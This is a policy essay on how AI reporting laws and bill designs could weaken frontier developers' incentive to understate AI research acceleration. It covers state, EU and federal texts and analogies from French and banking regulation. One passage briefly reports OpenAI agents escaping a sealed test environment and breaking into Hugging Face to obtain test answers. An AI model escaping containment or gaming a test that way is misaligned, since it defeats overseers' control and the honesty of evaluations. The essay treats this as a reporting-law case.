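# Regulatory designs that weaken the incentive to under-report AI capability gains

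## What a developer gains or loses by understating its research speed

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Laws define them by computing power, revenue or spending. These companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and do other parts of the research that produces the next model. If AI does enough of this work, each model arrives sooner and can start work on the next one sooner. Governments then have less time to notice a dangerous new ability and prepare for it, which is the main argument for making developers report how much AI speeds up their research.

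Developers know far more about their own research speed than any regulator does. If reporting a high figure triggers burdensome legal duties, such as an outside audit or a waiting period before release, a developer has a reason to report a low one. Understatement, or under-reporting, means reporting a lower figure than the developer's own best estimate. The crudest method is to give a false number, but a developer can also choose the one measure that happens to come out low, or describe a true result in words that make it sound smaller. People dispute the wording of Anthropic's August 2026 statement that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (recounted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

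### What the figure measures

AI research acceleration is how much faster a developer's models improve because AI does part of the research, expressed as a multiple of an earlier rate. If a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on a fixed scale of ability and now gain 20 because of AI, the acceleration is 2x.

The earlier rate matters as much as the present one. If the developer had picked a comparison year in which its models gained 12.5 points, its present pace would give a ratio of 1.6x. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had to choose a comparison period when it studied Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice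 as fast on well-specified tasks. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's own safety policy uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

Whether a reporting threshold applies can also depend on which causes of acceleration the law counts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's present acceleration. If the same share applied to a developer working at twice its old pace, then on the simplest reading AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the developer's AI research acceleration would be 1.8x. A duty that begins at 2x would apply to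 this developer only if the law counts the whole speed-up rather than just AI's part.

Acceleration and the share of research tasks that AI does are different measures, though people often confuse them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. AI could take over most of the work but hardly speed up progress if one human activity, such as setting the research direction, still holds up everything else. The arithmetic follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) list in *When AI Builds AI* among the ways automation might play out. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, the project takes half as long, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2x. If AI does 90%, the limit is 10x, and waiting for experiments to finish lowers it further.

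Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship 8x as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analyzed a closely related Anthropic figure and concluded that eight times the code means much less than eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. Output per researcher would still have more than doubled, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

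The other figure that people mistake for acceleration is how much faster staff feel they work. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff put the effect of the company's most capable internal model on their own work at about 12x on average, by Brinsa's account, while METR's estimate for the models was about 2x. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median 3x change in their speed but only a 1.4x to 2x change in the value of their work.

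Estimating how much faster staff work speeds up AI progress requires a model of how research works, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes this estimate from a productivity figure that Anthropic published with an earlier model. It treats research output as labour speed to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. Staff who work four times as fast on the same computers then produce 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times, as much research. Research drives about two thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs drive the rest, so models improve about 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 times as fast, or roughly 1.75x. The labour exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give about 1.3x and 2.1x.

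The reverse calculation varies even more. Redwood Research thinks staff would need to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra estimates about 10 times, partly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. Anthropic's own statement implied something like 40 times, if it was about the same quantity. A developer free to choose its conversion could turn the same staff survey answers into a figure above or below a 2x threshold.

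### Who holds the evidence

The company holds the records that would settle such questions: training results, scores of unreleased models, computing use, staffing, and researchers' opinions. In a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for research before releasing them, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

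Outsiders can test only the models they can access, which are mostly released ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) do this at METR for the abilities most relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add that those abilities are getting harder to measure. A developer's measurements can also conflict with outsiders'. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, points out that Anthropic's benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a new and steeper trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up in its own benchmarking as of August 2026. Anthropic may have seen a real change early, or its benchmarking may favor its own models. A regulator with only the two published trends would struggle to tell which.

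METR's study of Anthropic shows that evaluators with inside access can learn much more than outsiders, but still don't see everything. According to Lorica, over 11 weeks the team saw performance data for unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Brinsa reports that one of the most useful items was the date a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders would not have that date for a model that never went on sale. But even though Anthropic had agreed to the study, METR did not get to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

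### The reporting decision

A developer that has to file a figure faces a choice that a short inequality can describe. Let *t* be the true figure, meaning the developer's own best estimate, and *r* the figure it reports. *C* is the cost of the obligations that follow from a given report, so an honest report costs *C(t)* and a lower one costs *C(r)*. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers a false report and proves it, *F* the fine, and *L* the other losses that follow. The product *p(F + L)* is the expected sanction. An honest developer pays *C(t)*. An understating one pays *C(r)* plus the expected sanction. Understating therefore pays when

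*C(t) − C(r) > p(F + L)*

A law might impose nothing below 2x and obligations costing $100 million at 2x and above. This is a cliff-edge threshold, a reported value at which a large obligation begins all at once. A developer whose best estimate is 2.1x would save $100 million by reporting 1.9x. If *p* is 0.2, *F + L* must exceed $500 million for honest reporting to cost less, since 0.2 × $500 million is $100 million. If the fine and other losses total $300 million, the expected sanction is only $60 million and the developer gains $40 million by understating.

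*C* includes paperwork, but the largest cost is likely to be delay, which costs more as models improve. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) told a California working group on AI policy that more capable models may earn more, so a developer loses more when a transparency requirement holds up a release. A fine fixed in dollars therefore becomes a weaker deterrent over time. If the obligations in the example come to cost $200 million, *F + L* has to exceed $1 billion.

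The chance *p* is the chance that an investigator notices something is wrong multiplied by the chance of then proving it. If these are 50% and 40%, *p* is 0.2. If the law also requires proof that the developer meant to deceive, and this cuts the second chance to 10%, *p* drops to 0.05 and *F + L* must exceed $2 billion. Proof is also harder when the understatement is small. A developer at 4x that reports 1.9x has a large gap to hide, while one at 2.1x that reports the same figure is well within the range of honest disagreement. Yet if all the obligations begin at a single threshold, both save the same $100 million. The regulator therefore has the weakest case against developers just above the threshold, which gives them the strongest incentive to under-report.

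*L* covers lost contracts, investor lawsuits, resignations and regulators' distrust in later years. It can also include the obligations that the developer avoided. If the regulator imposes the missing $100 million of duties when it discovers the under-reporting, that sum counts towards the $500 million, so the fine and other losses need only exceed $400 million.

The reasoning above is too simple because it treats a company as a single actor that weighs only money. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, which IFP discusses, asking the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development. Such employees may not want their employer to report a low figure, and some of them will know the true one. There is also little direct evidence yet of deliberate understatement. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation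 "for fear of government intervention", but they cite no instance.

### What each design changes

Each of the six designs that a drafter might use works on a particular term.

| Design | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated obligations | *C(t) − C(r)* | Duties grow in small steps or continuously, so a slightly lower figure saves only a little |
| Reporting that triggers no penalty | *C(t) − C(r)* | A high figure brings no duty by itself; only the fear of later rules keeps the difference above zero |
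| Independent measurement | *r* and *p* | An outside body produces the figure, which takes *r* out of the developer's hands, or checks it, which raises *p* |
| Sanctions for false reports | *F*, and sometimes *L* | A proven false report costs more |
| Protection of insiders | *p* | Employees who know the true figure can come forward at less risk to themselves |
| Safe harbours for candour | *C(t)* or *F* | A developer pays less for disclosing a high figure in the prescribed way, or for correcting an old low one |

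Because *p* multiplies everything on the right-hand side, a heavy fine alone deters little. A $1 billion penalty with a 1% chance of proof deters as much as a $10 million penalty that is certain to be imposed. In the first example, raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the *F + L* needed for deterrence, bringing it to $250 million. Graduated obligations and penalty-free reporting instead reduce the gain from reporting a low figure, so they don't depend on anyone proving that a developer under-reported.

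The terms also affect one another. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants with government experience said companies had been willing to share information informally. The report raises the concern that strict legal duties could give company lawyers more say over what companies disclose. A larger *F* might then lead to vaguer reports, which are harder to prove false, so *p* would fall as *F* rises.

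### The pull towards a high figure

Developers also have reasons to look fast. Investors pay for a lead, customers want the best model, and researchers like to work where progress is being made. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results on AI research tests for marketing and recruiting, and to leave out weak ones or report them selectively. Toner and colleagues likewise mention selective disclosure to attract investment. In late November 2026, though no reporting rule required it, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

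If *B* stands for what a reported figure is worth to the developer with these audiences, understating pays only when

*C(t) − C(r) > p(F + L) + B(t) − B(r)*

The developer in the earlier example would save $100 million by understating and faces an expected sanction of $60 million. If the higher figure would bring in $50 million more from investors and customers, the right-hand side is $110 million and understating no longer pays. This commercial benefit can also lead a developer to overstate its speed. Where a high figure triggers no obligation, *C* is near zero, and a developer at 1.6x may prefer to report 2x. A regulator who removes every cost of reporting a high figure should expect some developers to overstate.

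*B* depends on who reads the report. A confidential filing can't impress anyone outside the agency, so confidentiality removes this incentive to report high speed, though Chan and colleagues have good reason to recommend it for sensitive data. It also lets a company emphasize its speed in interviews and understate it to the regulator. This is harder in a document that both investors and officials read, such as the S-1 that a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1 in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

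A high figure can also be bad publicity. CDT notes that a company may see disclosing hazardous abilities as a risk to its reputation, and a claim that AI is building AI can alarm the public as well as excite investors. *B* may rise with the reported figure up to some point and then fall, but no one seems to have measured where that point is.

### Low figures from honest developers

A developer can report a low figure without hiding anything. Lorica reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other labs. A developer with the same data could defend almost any number in that range. Scientific caution also favours lower figures, since researchers tend not to announce an effect until the evidence rules out its absence. If a company's best estimate were 2.2x, with a plausible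 range of 1.5x to 2.8x, a cautious scientist there might well say that the evidence does not yet establish that it has reached 2x.

A truthful annual report can also understate a developer's current pace. If the pace climbs steadily from 1x to 2x over a year, the report gives the year's average, 1.5x, when the actual pace is already 2x.

Reporting errors can also come from plain mistakes and badly chosen questions. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to be strong evidence, and objected that the argument overlooked how far AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. It still agreed that the risk from the models the report covered was very low. Nothing in the review's summary suggests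 that Anthropic meant to mislead, and a hurried analyst could easily miscount one answer.

A developer may report a low estimate out of honest caution or to deceive, but a third case is probably more common than either, in which a team with several defensible estimates settles on the one that causes the least trouble and comes to believe it. These cases can't be distinguished from the low report alone. Understatement means reporting below the developer's own best estimate, so proving it requires evidence of what that estimate was when the developer filed. That evidence is in internal drafts, private versions of the report and the memories of the staff who worked on it.

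## What AI developers must already report

None of the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York, Illinois and the European Union requires a developer to report how much its AI research is accelerating. The laws' reporting duties cover how a developer manages catastrophic risk, what its assessments of that risk have found, and any serious incidents.

California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced the unit on November 17 and that large developers must register by the day the act takes effect. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois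 General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Its first duties begin on January 1, 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish a risk framework and hire an auditor, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

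Two relevant bills are before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9477, on June 25, according to the House's official record. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them. The table gives their terms as introduced.

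| Law or bill | Who has to report | Reports that cover in-house models | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Risk summary every 3 months, or on the developer's own schedule, to the Office of Emergency Services; incidents within 15 days | Exempt from public-records law | $1 million per violation |
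| RAISE Act (New York) | Same | Risk summary every 3 months, or on an agreed schedule, to an office in the Department of Financial Services; incidents within 72 hours | Exempt, but the office may pass reports to other agencies | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same | Risk summary every 3 months, or on another schedule, to the state emergency management agency; incidents within 72 hours; yearly outside audit from 2028 | Exempt, including unredacted audit reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
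| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | No separate in-house summary; model report to the AI Office before release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Officials must protect trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties at two higher tiers of revenue and AI spending | Risk summary every 3 months, or on an agreed schedule, to an Under Secretary of Commerce; incidents within 72 hours; outside assessment every 6 months for the largest | Need-to-know access; state attorneys general may opt in | $1 million per violation per day |
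| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates | No regular report; listed events and capabilities within 7 days | Exempt from federal and state disclosure laws; limits on official use | $2 million per violation per day |

### Who has to report

The three state laws use the same thresholds. Any later fine-tuning counts toward the 10^26 operations, and the revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. New York used to define large developers by computing power but switched to California's revenue test in 2026, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

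A company has much less room to argue about its revenue or computing use than about its research speed. The California Legislature seems to have valued this, since it ordered the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to aim for ones that outsiders can verify. But neither number measures research acceleration. A model that stays under 10^26 operations falls outside the in-house duty even if it's the one the company's researchers rely on most.

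The FRONTIER Act adds spending to the test. A large developer would be one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds would be $5 billion and $10 billion. A company with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI development spending over three years would be too small for California's main duties but large under this bill. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

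The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set the thresholds that determine which developers must report, and specifies no number itself. The Secretary would give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities the bill makes reportable, which include speeding up AI research. A developer would therefore have a reason to understate its models' research ability before filing any report, since doing so might exempt it from reporting.

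### What agencies learn about in-house models

All three state laws require large developers to regularly give an agency a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

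Research speed isn't on that list. Suppose a developer's best estimate is that its research has accelerated 2.1x, and it concludes that none of the listed risks has grown. Its summary can omit the estimate and still be complete and true.

The word "any" also lets the company largely decide how much assessing to do. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI warn that such a rule gives a company a reason to do the risk assessment badly or skip it, because the duty to report depends on the assessment and the law sets no minimum for it.

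Research acceleration can become a legal matter indirectly. Each large developer must publish a framework with the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, and it can face a fine for breaking its own framework. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for research acceleration. A developer that wrote one into its legal framework would have to follow it, and to summarize the resulting catastrophic-risk assessments whenever it released a model. But the developer chooses what goes into the framework, and it can later remove the threshold if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

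Companies must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, so they never have to publish one for a model they keep internal.

Incident reporting rules are even less likely to cover research speed. The three states define a critical safety incident identically, and Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped their sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get the test answers. Only the fourth category could apply, and it requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in. A steady rise in research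 speed would not qualify, because it involves neither harm nor deception.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control even if no injury resulted. It would not make acceleration a reportable incident.

### Who can read the reports

An early version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments of in-house models. According to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments, lawmakers replaced this requirement with confidential summaries. The state agency that receives them must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

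The states differ on which reports an agency may share. New York's rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the office pass in-house summaries to other government bodies. California and Illinois expressly allow their agencies to forward incident reports but don't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because a summary might describe surprising developments in AI research that the federal government would want to know about. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

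A drafter who copies these clauses should check the cross-references. New York moved the duty to send in-house summaries into section 1422 of its law, but the clause that exempts those summaries from public disclosure still refers to section 1421. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but a company deciding how candid to be might not want to rely on that.

Record-keeping matters as much as secrecy because proving that a company understated its models' capabilities depends on internal evidence. The state laws require a company that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted version for five years, but they do not require it to keep the drafts and data behind a confidential summary. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring very large developers to keep the materials supporting each outside assessment for at least five years.

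### Late, missing and false reports

California's maximum fine was originally $10 million, according to the same legislative analysis, but lawmakers cut it to $1 million. Morrison Foerster reports that New York also cut its maximum fines by nine tenths. A first violation there can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

The two federal bills treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, which affects the maximum penalty more than the amount per violation does. For a report 90 days late, the maximum is $1 million in California, $90 million under the FRONTIER Act and $180 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act. Actual penalties could be far lower, since the AI Incident Reporting Act requires the Secretary to consider culpability and good faith.

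The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer believes its acceleration is 2.1x but reports 1.4x, the attorney general would have to show that this was a statement about catastrophic risk, and the developer could reply that the figure concerns productivity.

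The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower in that it does not expressly cover the confidential in-house summary. It applies to knowing inaccuracies in the public report that accompanies a released model. A separate clause covers misrepresentations that very large developers make after an outside assessment, but it does not expressly include the summary either. An enforcer might argue that a developer that sends a false summary has not met its duty to send one, and the general federal crime of lying to an agency would still apply. A drafter could settle the matter by extending the ban to every required filing.

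### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The Illinois audit, the first in a US state AI law, assesses whether a developer has complied with the statute's reporting section. That section covers the in-house summaries and bans false statements, so an auditor could in principle check whether a summary was true. The auditor gets unredacted materials and can't have a financial stake in the company, but the state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

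The FRONTIER Act would require a similar compliance audit of large developers. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body with a federal license to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. To get a license, an applicant would submit a plan covering its benchmarks, methods, staff qualifications and subcontractors to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The verifier could lose its license if it ignored its plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards and it had not warned of the problem.

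Verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine in-house use as well as released models. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time so that the company could not negotiate the wording first. Each report would have to disclose any material limit on the verifier's access. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, or showed that something the developer had told the government was misleading, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

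This is the strongest inspection power in any of the American texts, and it could reveal a lot about research speed. But the verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill does not require it to measure acceleration. The developer also chooses and hires its verifier. The drafters evidently saw a danger in this, because they ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to review the market's independence every year.

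Under this bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The bill doesn't stop the Secretary from relying on a developer's own reports to reach that finding, so a candid report could lead to a suspension. A developer that expects a high figure to lead to a suspension faces a very large *C(t)* in the reporting inequality, even though no stated threshold triggers one.

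### Model reports in the European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice details these duties, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. Signatories send the European AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before putting it on the market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with SB 53, which makes developers publish their transparency reports.

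The Code comes closer to covering research acceleration than any American law now in force. It lists automating AI research and development among the capabilities that signatories should consider when looking for systemic risks. A company's model report may therefore discuss whether a model can do research, but the company doesn't have to state how much faster it now improves its models.

The reporting rules are weakest for models that companies use in-house. Recital 97 of the Act exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so a frontier developer can't rely on the exemption. The larger gap is in timing, because the Code ties the model report to a model's release on the market, and a company may use the model for its own research long before then or never sell it.

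The Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. For a company with $50 billion in worldwide turnover, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion.

### The bill that names AI research

The AI Incident Reporting Act is the only one of the American texts that explicitly makes research acceleration reportable. A developer would have to file a report within seven days of learning that a designated model, "when unprompted", had shown that it could "materially accelerate or automate" the research, engineering or improvement of advanced AI. The duty would apply only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. It would also cover models that are not on sale.

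The first difficulty is the word "unprompted". People use these models by prompting them, as when an engineer asks an agent to make a training run cheaper. Taken literally, the word excludes most of the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic and leaves only cases where a model starts improving AI systems without being asked. The drafters may have meant to exclude tests in which evaluators deliberately elicit an ability from a model. But the bill's category for models that evade oversight explicitly excludes such tests, so a company's lawyers could argue that "unprompted" must mean something else. The simplest fix would be to delete the word.

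"Materially" has no number or baseline attached. A developer whose data support a wide range of estimates, as Anthropic's did, could choose the low end and decide that it had nothing material to report. This kind of understatement is harder to catch than a low figure, which a regulator can at least compare with other evidence.

The belief clause weakens the duty further, because a company that sincerely considers its own speed-up harmless does not have to report it, however poor its reasons. Adding "or should have known" would close that gap.

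Incident reports are also poorly suited to tracking gradual growth. A developer that filed at 1.5x and later reached 3x would have to file a supplement only if the rise counted as material new information about the same activity. The Secretary could fix much of this by rule, because the bill allows the Secretary to add reportable capabilities and specify what a report contains. A rule could require developers to report the multiple, the comparison period and the method, and to update the report every quarter.

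In return for candor, the bill would bar any government from using the information to regulate the developer that filed it or to bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. But officials could still use it to prevent or respond to a risk to national security or public safety, and they might well claim such a risk if a developer reported a startling acceleration figure.

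New York may be able to require a quarterly acceleration figure without a new statute, because section 1429 of its amended law authorizes the state's AI office to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The FRONTIER Act would probably remove this option, because it bars states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The federal Under Secretary could still ask for the figure, because the bill lets that official add to what very large developers must file after each outside assessment.

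## Replacing a single threshold with graduated obligations

In the earlier example, a $100 million duty began at exactly 2x. A regulator using graduated obligations might instead impose duties whose cost rises steadily, by $100 million per unit of acceleration above 1x. A developer at 1.5x would then bear $50 million, and one at 2x would bear $100 million. The table compares what three developers save by reporting 0.1 less than their best estimate.

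| Best estimate | Saving under the cliff at 2x | Saving under the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50x | Nothing | $10 million |
| 2.05x | $100 million | $10 million |
| 3.00x | Nothing | $10 million |

Graduated obligations reduce the incentive to under-report by nine tenths for a developer at 2.05x. But a developer at 1.5x, which had no reason to lie under a single threshold, now saves $10 million by reporting 1.4x.

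Which rule is better depends on how the expected sanction changes with the size of the understatement. Since small gaps are harder to prove, the expected sanction probably rises faster than the gap does. For example, if the expected sanction in millions of dollars is 500*g*², where *g* is the gap between the best estimate and the report, it is $5 million for a gap of 0.1 and $125 million for a gap of 0.5.

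Under graduated obligations, a developer that under-reports by *g* has a net gain of 100*g* − 500*g*² million dollars. This peaks at *g* = 0.1, so the developer under-reports by 0.1x. Under a single threshold at 2x, under-reporting is profitable whenever the expected sanction is below $100 million, which allows gaps of up to about 0.45x. Every developer with a true figure between 2x and 2.45x would report just under 2x.

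Graduated obligations produce more false reports than a single threshold, but much smaller ones. They also leave the regulator with more information. If developers face similar sanctions, they all under-report by about 0.1x, and the regulator can still see who is fastest and whether the pace is rising. Under a single 2x threshold, a report of 1.99x could come from a developer at 1.99x or from one at 2.4x.

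The difference is easier to judge as a delay. If acceleration doubles in a year, a developer takes about three and a half months to go from 2x to 2.45x, and a regulator using a single threshold imposes nothing during that time. With graduated obligations, under-reporting by 0.1 around 2x delays the developer's duties by about four weeks.

A single threshold encourages more honest reporting than graduated obligations when every developer is far from the threshold. If three developers are at 1.4x, 1.6x and 3x, none of them gains by under-reporting under a single threshold, while all three would report slightly low under graduated obligations. This advantage is temporary, because a fast-growing figure eventually takes each developer through the range where under-reporting is tempting. A drafter can also remove slower developers' reason to under-report by starting the graduated obligations higher,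 say at 1.8x, so that a developer at 1.5x has no obligations.

A single threshold can also make honest measurement errors expensive. A developer at 1.9x whose measurements scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.3 would measure above 2x about 37% of the time and owe $100 million, despite being below the threshold. Under the sloped schedule, an error of 0.3 would move its costs up or down by $30 million.

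### False reports and real shrinking

French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, share profits with staff and meet several other duties. Far more companies declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. Economists had interpreted this gap as a sign that companies avoid growing to 50 employees, and one study estimated that the duties cost 3.4% of French GDP.

*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recounted employees from payroll records, which an employer can't easily falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that declared fewer employees than their payroll showed rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Many companies on both sides of the threshold miscounted, but careless counting wouldn't produce a jump at exactly 50. Leaving out one employee also became suddenly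 more common at a true size of 50, leaving out two at 51, and so on, because companies were subtracting whatever number got them to 49.

Under-reporting their size let companies avoid having a works council. The share of companies with one jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49, but hardly moved when true size did. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) explain why companies got away with it in their longer study, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. Labour law used a different headcount, which was hard to calculate and which employers never had to declare. Unions and employees relied on the figure in the company's published accounts, and nobody punished companies for misstating it. The companies that under-reported grew about as fast as the others.

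A threshold in American securities law produced more substantive changes. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million were exempt, at first temporarily, from the expensive duty to assess their financial controls and have an auditor check them. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies with a reason to stay under the threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings than comparable companies. The lower earnings may partly reflect accounting choices, but cancelling an investment actually makes a company smaller.

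Economists call an unusual number of values just below a threshold "bunching". Bunching alone doesn't show whether companies lied or shrank. The French researchers could tell because they had a second measure that the companies didn't control. They also had data on thousands of companies, while a regulator of frontier AI will have only five or six developers, too few for bunching to be visible. The closest substitute is to track each developer's figures over time. If a developer's figure climbs steadily to 1.9x and then stays there for three quarters while staff surveys and test scores keep rising, the regulator should inspect that developer.

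Real reductions made to stay below a threshold may also be less of a problem here than in France. The public gets some of the extra time the rule was meant to provide if a developer slows its automated research to stay below 2x, but not if it moves the research to an affiliate the law doesn't cover. A drafter should therefore count affiliates' research in the figure, but let developers lower it by slowing down.

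### The Basel traffic-light test

Bank supervisors have used a graduated rule against understating risk since the 1990s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, let large banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. A bank that understated its risk could hold less capital, so the committee added a test in 1996.

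1. Each day the bank estimates its value at risk, the loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100.
2. The bank then compares the estimate with the day's actual result. A loss larger than the estimate counts as an exception.
3. After 250 trading days, about a year, the bank adds up the exceptions. An accurate model produces 2.5 on average.
4. The number of exceptions sets a multiplier. The bank's capital requirement is normally this multiplier times its average value at risk over the last 60 days.

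| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

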